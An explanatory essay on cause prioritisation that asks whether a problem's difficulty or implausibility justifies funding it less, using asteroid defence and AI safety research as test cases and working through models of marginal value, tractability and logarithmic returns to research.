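# Is difficulty or implausibility a good reason to give an intervention lower priority? Asteroid defence and AI safety research compared

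## What does the argument say, and where does it come from?

People who give to charity, or who choose what to work on, often want to know which use of their money or time would do the most good. Comparing the options is usually called cause prioritisation. The options are called interventions, meaning anything people could spend money or work on to bring about a good result or prevent a bad one. People often drop interventions that look too hard or too speculative. This is sometimes reasonable, but the argument for doing so combines several different objections, and one of its steps doesn't follow as it stands.

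Asteroid defence and AI safety research often serve as test cases. Asteroid defence means finding asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth and deflecting any that are on course to hit it. AI safety research is work on making advanced AI systems do what their developers and society intend, and on keeping them from causing a catastrophe. Both address existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

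### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument is short:

1. Money and working hours are limited, so whatever goes to one intervention is no longer there for another.
2. A hard or speculative project is less likely to succeed than an easy, well-understood one.
3. So the next unit of money or work does more good in the easy project.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, applies it to its own work. It says that there are dozens of published risks, that its budget and man-hours are finite, and that doing the most good may mean ignoring some risks altogether. The second premise is also fairly safe, at least when other things are equal.

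The third line does not follow from the second. The second line is about a project's overall chance of success, while the third is about marginal value, which is the good that the next unit of money or work does, given what people are already spending. A project can have a high chance of success and a low marginal value, or the reverse. Suppose that two projects would each save 1,000 lives if they succeeded. The easy one has a 90 per cent chance of success on its present budget, and another million dollars would raise that to 90.1 per cent. The hard one has a 5 per cent chance, and another million would raise it to 6 per cent. The easy project is eighteen times as likely to succeed on its present budget, but the extra million would save one life there on average, compared with ten in the hard project.

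If the 6 were changed to 5.01, the easy project would win by ten to one. So the example shows only that the overall chance of success isn't enough to decide which project is better, not that hard projects are better. Anyone who uses the argument therefore needs a further premise, that extra money raises the chance of success less when that chance is low.

The second thing missing from the argument is the value of success. The standard way to include it is to calculate expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, with the results added up. A programme with a 90 per cent chance of saving 10 lives (and otherwise saving none) has an expected value of 9 lives. One with a 5 per cent chance of saving 1,000 has an expected value of 50. For the next unit of money, the relevant figure is the change in the probability of success multiplied by the value of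 success, and people who give the argument from difficulty usually mention neither factor.

### Hard, or hard to believe?

"Too hard" and "too speculative" are different complaints. Difficulty here means the total resources needed to solve a problem, and often nobody knows that total even to within a factor of ten. Clearing a blocked drain of unknown length is difficult in this sense. It may take an afternoon or two weeks, but it is certain that the blockage is there and that digging will reach it.

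An intervention can seem implausible because people doubt the danger, the method or the estimated benefit. Someone who won't pay for a wolf-proof fence around a garden in central London doubts the danger. Someone with arthritis who won't buy a copper bracelet doubts the method. A householder who knows that the house is cold and that new windows keep heat in, but doesn't believe the salesman who promises to cut the heating bill by 80 per cent, doubts the estimate. These doubts call for different evidence, so a photograph of a wolf in the next street would address the first but not the other two.

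In practice people mix the complaints. Under *Our society lacks good self-preservation mechanisms*, a post on LessWrong (an online forum about reasoning and, increasingly, about AI), one commenter objected that the realistically existential risks seemed "almost impossible to prepare against on any realistic scale", which is a point about difficulty or possibly about method. Another said that much of the list of risks was familiar from science fiction and so easy to file under "interesting but fanciful", but granted that this was no reason to dismiss them.

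In a June blog post, GiveWell (2010), an organisation that evaluates charities, called the risks and upsides of artificial intelligence enormous and regretted that many people laugh the subject off. In the same post, it judged that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity that worked on this danger, was not a strong opportunity for a donor. These judgements are consistent, because a person can believe a danger is serious and still doubt a particular organisation or method for addressing it.

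In the comments on GiveWell's blog in August 2010, Ian Turner objected that the case for giving held only if a donor could be confident that the charity's work was effective, and asked what would follow if an attempt to reduce existential risk ended up bringing about the end of life. Paul Crowley replied that, for anyone who accepts the multiplication, the expected change in the risk is enough, even without confidence. Crowley is right about the arithmetic, but Turner's worry about harm still matters, because a project that might do harm can have an expected value below zero, while difficulty alone can only lower the value of extra help towards zero. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, another LessWrong post, argued that donations to the Institute made existential risk worse on balance, because extravagant claims by Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, put people off the whole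 subject.

*Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* presents the case for donating to the Institute as strongly conjunctive, meaning that several premises must all be true for the donation to be worthwhile. If there are five independent premises, each with a probability of 80 per cent, the probability that all five are true is only about a third. A careful donor should apply this discount, but a factor of three matters little when comparing two options whose payoffs differ by a factor of a thousand.

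### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Prioritisers commonly split marginal value into three parts that are easier to think about one at a time. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives. Tractability is the share of the problem, or the chance of solving it, that a given percentage increase in resources can be expected to buy. Multiplied together in the right units, they give the good that an extra dollar does:

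good per extra dollar = (good per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase per extra dollar)

The last factor is where neglectedness comes in. A million dollars is a 1 per cent increase for a field that spends $100 million a year and a 10 per cent increase for one that spends $10 million. Here is an invented example with a tractable problem and a stubborn one:

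| | Tractable problem | Stubborn problem |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by solving all of it | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Present spending | $100 million | $10 million |
| Share solved by 1% more spending | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Cost of that 1% | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Lives saved per extra $1 million | 50 | 1,000 |

Extra money does twenty times as much good on the stubborn problem, even though it is fifty times less tractable, because it is a hundred times larger and gets a tenth of the funding. The last row assumes that progress per extra dollar on the stubborn problem stays the same for funding increases of up to 10 per cent. If the problem's scale were only 10,000 lives, its figure would fall to 10 per million dollars, and extra money would do more good on the tractable problem. Difficulty matters in this framework, but it is one of three factors.

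Grant-makers ask much the same questions. *Asteroid Detection*, a March 2013 review by Open Philanthropy, which advises large donors, covers what the problem is, what interventions are possible and who else is working on it.

### The LessWrong exchange of August 2010

An early and unusually explicit dispute about asteroids, AI and other risks took place on LessWrong, before most of this vocabulary had settled. It began when a contributor writing as XiXiDu published *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, referring to the Singularity Institute. XiXiDu objected mainly to the estimate. XiXiDu found the arguments on the site reasonably consistent, but they seemed to depend on one another, and XiXiDu could not tell what evidence supported them as a whole. The post drew over 500 comments.

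On 17 August another contributor took up the question in *Other Existential Risks* (2010). This poster read the Institute as claiming that, at the margin, the best way for an organisation with its resources to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe was to promote research on "friendly" AI (AI whose goals are compatible with human survival and flourishing) and to work against unsafe AI. Because this claim is comparative, the poster asked for quantitative estimates of what work on AI would achieve and what the same effort would achieve against other existential risks. As far as the poster knew, the Institute had published neither.

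The poster then considered the reasons people on the site gave for putting AI first. Yudkowsky expected superhuman AI within one to ten decades, probably towards the lower end. The poster conceded that the Institute's claim was true if this forecast was correct, but said nobody there had explained in detail why one should expect superhuman AI so soon. Others held that a friendly AI would deal with all the remaining risks. The poster replied that perhaps it would, but it might be so far off that humanity would first have to survive those risks without its help. Others argued that AI deserved priority because it got so little attention. The poster thought every existential risk got little attention, and suspected that some problems may be neglected "precisely because people know that there's nothing that can be done about them".

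Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, answered that it depends on where the attention comes from. Societies mostly guard against existential risks as a by-product of guarding against smaller disasters. They fund defences against engineered diseases because an ordinary outbreak would kill many people, and they work to prevent nuclear war because of its expected casualties, with little thought of extinction. If so, a risk with no smaller, more familiar version may go unfunded for reasons unrelated to whether work on it is hopeless.

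One commenter tried to supply the missing method by suggesting that the value of work on a risk should depend on the current probability that it causes an existential disaster, the total current spending on it in dollars, and the relative reduction in risk from a 1 per cent increase in resources. These are very nearly scale, neglectedness and tractability, with probability replacing scale because every disaster on the list counts as equally final. A sceptic replied that the first and third numbers would be made up for almost any risk. The only exception the sceptic could think of was asteroid impacts, where spending already seemed adequate. Asked how else to choose, given that people will either act or not act, the sceptic answered that society would go on choosing by bad reasoning and inertia whatever procedure anyone proposed. That may be a fair prediction, but it doesn't help a donor choose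 between risks.

A participant in *Other Existential Risks* thought the asteroid risk was worth considering because it might be cheap to eliminate, even though it was nowhere near the top of the list. A friend, a graduate student in applied physics, had suggested that this might cost $100 million or less, maybe as little as $10 million. Someone else recalled that the United States government had been unwilling to spend the few million dollars needed for a survey of the whole sky. Nobody gave a source for any of these figures, and they cover different things, since a survey finds asteroids but doesn't deflect them. The figures also look low. According to Open Philanthropy, by 2013 the B612 Foundation, a non-profit, was raising money for a single detection satellite that it expected to cost $450 million.

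Shulman doubted that asteroids were a cost-effective target. In another discussion on the site, he called the problem mostly solved because astronomers had already tracked all the asteroids of the size that killed the dinosaurs, though another commenter disputed that. His doubt had nothing to do with difficulty. A new donor can achieve little on a problem that is easy, real and well understood if earlier donors have already funded the most valuable work.

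The poster concluded that nobody had enough information to rank the existential risks with any confidence, that reasonable people could differ, and that the best course for the time being was to learn more about all of them. The poster thought the Institute could credibly make its claim about AI, but not with confidence.

On 24 February 2014 the poster added a note at the top to say that the Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had changed substantially since 2010 and that the criticisms no longer applied to it. So the post is poor evidence about the organisation in later years, but the request for a comparison between risks doesn't depend on who runs the Institute.

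### Why asteroids and AI became the standard pair

Asteroids suit the argument from difficulty well. Their orbits follow mechanics that physicists have tested for centuries, and the Moon's craters record past impacts, so researchers can estimate the danger and defend the estimate. Open Philanthropy cites a small figure from 2010 of 91 deaths a year, averaged over very rare disasters. In the comments on *Neil deGrasse Tyson on killer asteroids*, another LessWrong post, one reader pointed out that truly existential impacts happen about once in 100 million years, and that astronomers had already found over 90 per cent of the asteroids big enough to cause one. Asteroids are also easy to explain. A participant in the 2010 exchange called them a good "poster child" for existential risk because they don't provoke the scepticism that other risks do.

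The risk from AI could not be estimated from past events, as the asteroid risk could be from craters. In the same exchange, one commenter put the AI threat at between 10 and 50 per cent, while admitting to a bias, and the sceptic declined to give a number. The disagreement continued beyond the forum, and AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing against existential risk from AI* collects published arguments that the danger is overstated or unreal, including one by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. But if even the lower of that commenter's figures were anywhere near right, the danger would be thousands of times larger than the one from asteroids. Astronomers have measured the asteroid risk and found it small, while the AI risk may be enormous and nobody knows how to measure it in the same way. Comparing the two therefore sets the argument from difficulty against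 the argument from scale about as sharply as any two real causes can.

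## How much does difficulty reduce the value of extra effort?

The argument from difficulty assumes that extra money raises the chance of success less when a problem is harder. That is usually true, but the size of the reduction matters. If extra money always raised the chance of success a tenth as much for a problem ten times as hard, difficulty would deserve as much weight as scale. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the reduction is usually much smaller.

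### A problem of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then director of research at the donor-advice organisation Giving What We Can, set out a simple model in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). His examples of such problems included building an economical fusion reactor and settling the Goldbach conjecture, an old question about prime numbers. Nobody knows how much effort either would take, even to within a factor of ten. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but it repeats a known task many times, so planners could estimate the cost fairly well.

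In the model, spending on a problem achieves nothing until the total reaches a threshold, D, at which point the whole problem is solved. Nobody knows D, so we can only assign probabilities to its possible values. Cotton-Barratt was considering cases of deep ignorance, where no tenfold range (from X to 10X) has more than about a 30 per cent chance of containing D, so the probabilities must stretch over several orders of magnitude. He expected them to form a smooth hump on a logarithmic scale, which he approximated with a flat box, meaning that every tenfold range between the lowest plausible difficulty, x, and the highest, y, is equally likely to contain D. This approximation is crude, but it was never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the middle of the curve he drew.

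Suppose that D lies somewhere between $1 million and $10 billion, with its probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each of the four tenfold ranges then has a 25 per cent chance of containing D. Raising total spending from $1 million to $10 million therefore adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion adds the same amount but costs a thousand times as much. Each doubling of the total within this range adds about 7.5 percentage points. This pattern, in which each doubling of total resources brings the same expected progress, is called logarithmic returns.

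Now suppose that people have spent z without success. D must be larger than z, so the part of the box below z drops out, and all the remaining probability lies between z and y. Measured in natural logarithms, that range has a width of ln(y/z). The next unit of spending covers only the strip from z to z + 1, which has a width of very nearly 1/z. Dividing the strip by the range gives:

chance that the next unit solves the problem = 1 / (z × ln(y/z))

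In the example, the next million dollars has about a 1.4 per cent chance of solving the problem after $10 million of unsuccessful spending, and about a 0.2 per cent chance after $100 million.

The formula assumes that someone is certain to succeed by the time spending reaches y. If the probability of that is only p, the chance becomes p / (z × ln(y/z)). Failure should lower p as well as narrow the range. Suppose that after $1 million has been spent without success, someone gives even odds that $10 billion would be enough. If spending reaches $100 million, still without success, they should lower those odds to one in three. But ln(y/z) also shrinks, so p/ln(y/z) rises a little, from 0.054 to 0.072, while 1/z falls a hundredfold. The next million is therefore much less likely to bring success, because past spending has grown.

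A different assumption gives nearly the same answer. A person who knows nothing about the scale of D should hold beliefs of the same shape whether they count in dollars or in billions of dollars. Those beliefs follow a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very large values. After z units of spending without success, the next unit has an α/z chance of success, where α is larger when the tail is thinner. An α of 0.15 corresponds to a chance of about 10 per cent each time total spending doubles.

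Cotton-Barratt took the Pareto version from Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen, who had applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. MIRI's *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that Fallenstein and Mennen were predicting when people would have a clear idea of how much work remained, rather than when AGI would arrive. One drawback of this version is that it implies enough money would solve any problem. Another is that few people have any intuition about α, whereas most can at least guess an upper limit for the cost.

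Both versions leave some chance of an easy solution even after long failure. In 2026, Physics World described a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that people had failed to solve for 60 years. A large language model found a different approach, which led to a correct proof less than a page long. This case shows that such solutions are possible but not how common they are, since old problems that stay unsolved don't make the news.

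### From the chance of success to its value

If a research problem is soluble, someone will probably solve it eventually, so the main effect of extra work is to bring the solution forward. (A problem with a deadline needs a different calculation, because a solution that comes too late is worth nothing.) In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt compared spending a dollar on research now with investing it for a year and spending it then. Write the chance that the dollar solves the problem this year as k/z, and let B be the benefit of having the solution a year earlier. Then:

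expected benefit of a dollar of research now = k × B / z

Waiting a year earns interest at rate i, so a sole funder should keep spending until kB/z falls to i, which happens when total spending reaches kB/i. A k of 1/15 roughly fits an even chance of success before total effort reaches a thousand times today's. With that k and interest of 3 per cent, spending should continue until the total is about twice the yearly benefit of a solution.

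The three terms match the three factors that prioritisers use: B is scale (measured here as the benefit of one year), 1/z is neglectedness and k is tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three-factor framework, and he thought the match was some evidence in its favour. It also gave him a way to put a number on tractability, which had been the vaguest of the three:

k = θ × p / ln(y/z)

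Here p is the probability that the problem is solved by the time spending reaches y, and ln(y/z) reflects how far away success might be. The remaining term, θ, corrects for the ways real beliefs differ from the box, especially about whether success is currently within reach. Extra work has almost no value if either p or θ is close to zero. For a perpetual motion machine, p is practically zero. Sending people to other stars may well be possible one day, so p need not be small, but θ is close to zero because nobody could do it soon at any plausible level of spending.

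The logarithm can't do that. The table shows k for a problem with an even chance of success by y, when θ is 1:

| Highest plausible total, as a multiple of spending so far (y/z) | ln(y/z) | k when p = 0.5 | k when p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.217 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.109 | 0.054 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.036 | 0.018 |

Raising the highest plausible difficulty from ten times present spending to a million times lowers the value of extra work only sixfold. So a donor who is unsure whether a problem might take a thousand or a million times the work done so far can be wrong without much harm. But an error in p changes the estimate by the same proportion, so halving p halves the value of extra work.

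The sixfold figure applies to a problem that might take a million times as much work, not to one that certainly will. Suppose that total spending on a problem grows at a steady annual rate f, that the problem is solved when the total reaches D, and that an extra dollar from one donor doesn't change what others give. Annual spending will be f × D when the problem is solved, so a dollar given today brings the solution forward by 1/(f × D) of a year. If people know D, and one problem is ten times as hard as another, a dollar brings its solution forward by only a tenth as much.

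If people don't know D, they have to average 1/D over the box, which gives very nearly 1/(z × ln(y/z)), the same expression as before. About nine-tenths of the value of the next dollar comes from the possibility that the problem needs less than ten times what people have already spent. If y is ten times z, this is certain (given success by y at all). If y is a million times z, its probability is one in six, which explains the sixfold drop. A donor who thinks a problem is very hard therefore needs to ask whether there are good grounds for ruling out the easy end of the range. If there are, θ should be small, and the mild effect of the logarithm no longer applies.

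### Fusion power and medical research

For quick estimates where several funders are active, Cotton-Barratt recommended a version that uses current annual spending, R, in place of the total so far:

benefit per extra dollar = p × B / (R × ln(y/z))

He applied it to nuclear fusion, assuming that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, that a working technology would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is an even chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so each extra dollar returns 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22.

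The inputs were illustrative, and Cotton-Barratt said that a careful calculation would need "better-researched numbers". With other inputs, the return would still be about $7 if the even chance of success came only after a million times present spending, but it would be $2.20 if either the technology were worth $100 billion a year or p were 5 per cent. The case for fusion therefore depends much more on what it would be worth and whether it will work at all than on how long the research might take.

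The method also assumes that a new donor neither attracts other funders nor drives them away, though either could happen. Cotton-Barratt guessed that in most cases the modelling assumptions introduced at most a two- or threefold error. In his overview of the series, he called the models crude and described them as a starting point for rough estimates.

Giving What We Can's *How valuable is medical research?* (2014) applies the same reasoning to a whole field. Cotton-Barratt estimated that the effort going into medical research was equivalent to $600 billion a year, growing at 3 per cent annually, and guessed that each year's progress gives people about 2 million extra years of healthy life. Because someone else would eventually have made the same discoveries, the benefit of extra research shrinks by 3 per cent a year as funding grows, and adds up to about 33 times the first year's benefit.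 The result, which rests on several guesses, was roughly $8,500 per extra year of healthy life, with a 90 per cent interval from $2,000 to $36,000.

Max Dalton, an intern who worked with Cotton-Barratt, applied the techniques to diseases of the developing world. He estimated that research on them saves 13.9 healthy years of life per $1,000, or about $72 for each healthy year, but warned that the uncertainty was large. The two studies use slightly different units, but their results still differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Under the model, uncertainty about how much work remains could hardly produce a gap that wide, so most of the gap would have to come from the other terms, such as how many people benefit and how little has been spent so far.

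### Does tractability vary by more than a hundredfold?

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, drew a bolder conclusion from logarithmic returns. He argued that tractability spans only about two orders of magnitude for most problems worth analysing, compared with four on the scoring scales of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. He thought that people too easily suggest that one cause is 100 times less tractable than another. In his example, one person says that cause A is 300 times larger than cause B. The other agrees, but suggests that A may be 100 times less tractable, which would remove most of its advantage.

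Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10 per cent chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10 per cent. Kwa thought that most problems that are soluble in theory are more tractable than that. With a thousand times the present resources, he would expect humanity to have a much better than 10 per cent chance of starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open question in mathematics. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved by one doubling, and such opportunities are rare when the stakes are high. Most problems should therefore have between a 1 and 100 per cent chance of being solved per doubling. Kwa excluded problems that nobody knows how to approach and those whose returns are far from logarithmic.

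One commenter asked whether Kwa was assuming his conclusion when he supposed that each doubling solves a similar fraction of a problem. Kwa replied that his assumption was about a single problem and his conclusion was about differences between problems. These are separate claims, but the assumption alone doesn't imply the conclusion, because each doubling could solve the same fraction of a problem and that fraction could be one in a million. Kwa's lower limit on the fraction comes from his judgement about Mars, the Riemann hypothesis and similar cases. So the argument isn't circular, but it depends on that judgement being sound.

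In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the lower limit depends mostly on p, the probability of success by y. If success by y were certain, a return of 1 per cent per doubling would require the possible difficulties to span 100 doublings, with the hardest case taking about 10^30 times the work done so far. No realistic uncertainty about the work required is that wide. A more ordinary route to 1 per cent is a span of ten doublings and a p of only 10 per cent. The model also allows p to be far lower. Kwa's range is plausible for problems that informed people think they have a fair chance of solving, but it can't be used to show that a doubtful problem is one of them.

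Another exchange in the comments bears on how fast p should fall. Kwa thought that a high-school student who had worked on a problem for 100 hours without success probably had more than a 1 per cent chance of solving it in the next 100, even if it looked very hard, because the student might hit on a trick. A commenter answered that a student who had already tried every tool they knew, and could neither learn new material nor get hints, might reasonably put the chance below 1 per cent. Kwa conceded that his own estimate could be below 1 per cent for some kinds of problem. A research field is usually more like a student who can keep learning, since it can recruit people and borrow methods, but a field that has run out of ideas is closer to the commenter's case.

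A further objection is that tractability depends on how people define a problem. Suppose a researcher will make AI safe after 20 years of work. Someone could define the problem as the whole task of making AI safe, or as only the part that will be solved by tomorrow. Both problems call for the same work today and have received the same resources so far. But the next day's work solves all of the small problem and a tiny fraction of the large one, so their tractabilities differ enormously. One commenter suspected that people tend to define problems so that most of the work still lies ahead, citing world hunger. Fewer than one person in ten is undernourished, yet hardly anyone describes the problem as 90 per cent solved. If people defined every problem this way, tractabilities would look alike partly because of the definitions.

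This objection limits what anyone can conclude from tractability alone, but it does not change how much good a dollar does. If a programme feeds a tenth of the people who are now undernourished, it solves 10 per cent of the remaining problem, or 1 per cent of a problem defined to include everyone who already has enough to eat. The larger problem has ten times the scale, so scale multiplied by tractability is the same. A donor who compares two causes by tractability alone can easily be comparing how the problems are defined. Multiplying the factors together, or comparing particular projects, avoids this.

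### Do real research fields show logarithmic returns?

The box describes what someone should expect from a single problem before knowing the answer. In *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt gave a reason to expect actual returns across a whole field to follow a similar pattern. Suppose a field contains many problems, with difficulties spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, and hard problems are on average worth no more than easy ones. About as many problems will cost between $10 million and $100 million to solve as between $1 million and $10 million. Solving the harder batch will cost about ten times as much and bring no more total benefit.

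He tested this approximation with a spreadsheet of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before, with people working on them in parallel. When total spending rose from 200 units to 1,000, the value of an extra unit fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, compared with a fifth under exactly logarithmic returns. The approximation is less accurate near the beginning and end of a field, or where one discovery matters more than all the others together.

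If every doubling of resources buys the same amount of progress, and resources double at regular intervals, progress should be steady. Most of the evidence comes from testing this prediction. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries were arriving at a constant rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States had also grown roughly in a straight line despite exponentially growing spending, though he noted that the loss of easy targets may not fully explain this.

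Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For technology as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate that the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly the same.

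*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) draws on the largest body of data, 213 million publications and 7.6 million patents. The number of publications grew exponentially, but the paper's index of knowledge grew almost linearly, overall and within disciplines, with changes of slope that often coincided with breakthroughs. The choice of index probably explains part of this result. Kang and colleagues based it on the entropy of the citation network, a measure of how much information the network holds. The entropy of a network of N papers can't exceed the logarithm of N, so when the number of papers grows exponentially, the index can't grow faster than linearly for long. Kang and colleagues also acknowledged that the index is not yet widely accepted.

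Kwa pointed to mathematics, where people prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grows exponentially. The data behind this are thin. For *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) collected 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 of them settled. A constant rate of 1 per cent a year fitted reasonably well, but so did other distributions, and they concluded that the data were too few and conditions too changeable to settle the question. Bergal used a similar list for the AI Impacts study *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* and found that half of all conjectures remain open after about 117 years, which is closer to 0.6 per cent a year. Bergal warned that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone has solved it.

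Returns may fall off more slowly in young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. If returns follow a square root, doubling the resources lowers the value of the next unit by about 30 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if they are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of first-rate contributors is only a rough measure of progress.

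*Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which researchers either catch up with what others know or push the frontier forward. The frontier's speed grows with the square root of the number of researchers, because a larger community spends more of its time catching up. Under this model, a twentyfold increase in researchers should have made progress more than four times as fast. The rate of progress has been roughly constant since 1930, which fits the model only if later steps were also harder.

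Steady progress alongside growing resources is limited evidence that extra effort helps, because the same pattern would appear if extra researchers made no difference and progress had another cause. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tested this possibility with data on American productivity and research from 1948 to 2014 and could not rule it out at the usual level of statistical confidence. Productivity and the number of researchers had risen together so smoothly that the 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for separating the effect of research effort from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. They did find a statistically significant effect of effort in Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record every test they run, but they called this evidence weak because developers may work more when the prospects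 look good.

Erdil and colleagues also estimated the return to research, which is the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of research input. (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that this ratio measures the return exactly only when output grows at a constant rate.) A return of 1 means that efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Their estimates were about 0.25 for American productivity, 0.8 for Stockfish, and between 1.1 and 3.5 for four other kinds of software, with wide margins of error. If progress is measured in doublings of efficiency, each doubling of effort produced about fourteen times as much progress in the best of these fields as in the worst. That is well within Kwa's hundredfold range, but researchers can make such estimates only for fields with measurable progress, so the sample excludes problems on which everyone is still stuck.

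## When is difficulty a good reason to put a problem aside?

One commenter on Kwa's argument called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", a starting guess that anyone who understands the problem's structure should be ready to drop. Kwa also limited his claim in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* with the words "except in specific circumstances". In some of those circumstances, extra work is worth far less than the logarithmic model implies, so difficulty is a good reason to work on a different problem.

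### Impossible goals, missing methods and distant ones

A perpetual motion machine would supply energy without using any up. Suppose one would be worth $10 trillion a year, and the few people trying to build one spend a total of $1 million a year. If a thousand times the present resources would give a one-in-a-million chance of success, Cotton-Barratt's formula for quick estimates would give a return of about $1.45 per dollar. If the chance were one in a billion, the return would be about a seventh of a cent per dollar.

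So a donor can dismiss a project with such a large payoff and so little funding only if there are grounds for thinking its chance of success is practically zero, not just very low. Here there are such grounds, because physicists have tested the conservation of energy for well over a century without finding an exception. A long record of failure is much weaker evidence. In the earlier example, spending a hundred times as much without success lowered the probability only from a half to a third.

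Other goals may be possible, but nobody knows where to start. Richard Hamming (1986), in *You And Your Research*, a talk about his career as a mathematician at Bell Labs, named three physics problems that nobody there had worked on in his time: time travel, teleportation and antigravity. Success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money. Hamming still didn't count them as important problems, "because we do not have an attack". He considered a problem important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it.

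The true laws of physics might allow teleportation, but the known laws give researchers no place to start. Kwa therefore suggested that a would-be teleportation researcher might do best to study an area of physics that could lead to a new theory. If such a career had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a new theory, and that theory had a 1 in 100 chance of permitting teleportation, the career would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of helping. That would hardly justify funding it for the sake of teleportation, though it may be well worth funding for the sake of physics.

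Hamming said that most great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind while they look for a way to attack them, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one. His colleague Claude Shannon wanted a good method of coding messages but had no idea how to construct one. He made a random code and asked instead how well the average random code would perform. He proved that the average was arbitrarily good, so at least one good code had to exist. When nobody has a way to attack a problem, there is little point in paying for a large research programme, but a few people can keep looking for a way at low cost.

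Physics permits travel to other stars, and engineers have ideas about how to do it, but success is far out of reach at any likely budget. Suppose informed people are sure that it would take at least 10,000 times the resources spent so far, and perhaps a million times. Under the threshold model, the next dollar is then worth less than a three-thousandth of what it would be worth if the range of plausible costs began at present spending. Almost all of that loss comes from ruling out the lower costs. If cumulative spending grew by 3 per cent a year, it would take about 310 years to reach the lowest plausible cost.

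We have good reason to rule out a cheap crewed starship, because anyone can calculate the least energy it needs to reach a given speed, and this sets a minimum cost whatever the design. We can't derive a minimum cost from the mere impression that a problem is enormous.

### When people know part of the cost

The commenter who described logarithmic returns as an ignorance prior gave the example of a COVID vaccine. When the disease emerged, nobody had spent anything on one, so the logarithmic model would make the second million dollars look very valuable. But the work included getting doses to billions of people. Increasing total spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have appreciably raised the chance of that, whereas increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have.

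Cotton-Barratt had listed the combination of a task of unknown difficulty with a large, predictable one among the cases where his model might fail. Suppose that making and distributing the doses costs $10 billion, and that the research costs somewhere between $1 million and $10 billion, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Spending the first $10 billion then gives no chance of finishing the job, while spending another $100 million raises the chance to 50%.

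If governments are certain to buy the doses, a donor to research can ignore that known cost and consider only the research, where returns may be roughly logarithmic again. If nobody will buy them, the research may achieve very little. Early money can also be valuable because it attracts later money, but the commenter thought it obvious that far more than $2 million would follow in this case, whatever the first donors did.

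Fixed costs of this kind also undermine the usual rule of giving wherever the next dollar does most good. *concave and convex altruism*, an essay on increasing and diminishing returns, describes projects in which donors must cross a "valley of zero marginal impact" before they start to make a difference. A donor who follows the rule will never start funding such a project, even if it is the best one available. If a project needs ten equal gifts, for example, each donor should give only if the other nine will. Fundraising platforms can help by holding pledges until the total reaches a target.

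Efforts at political and institutional change may often achieve little until they pass a threshold. A campaign that wins 45 per cent of the vote, for example, usually changes no law. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi criticises effective altruism (a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good) for its working assumption of diminishing returns. If he is right, a small donor may have good reason to leave a large reform alone even when a group of donors has good reason to fund it.

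A hard problem is also safer to take on when the resources it needs have a known limit. Cotton-Barratt considered a goal that people can certainly reach by a slow, repetitive method, though there may be a quicker one. The slow method limits the total resources needed, however hard it is to find a shortcut. Someone who looks only at the failed shortcuts will think the problem is harder than it is.

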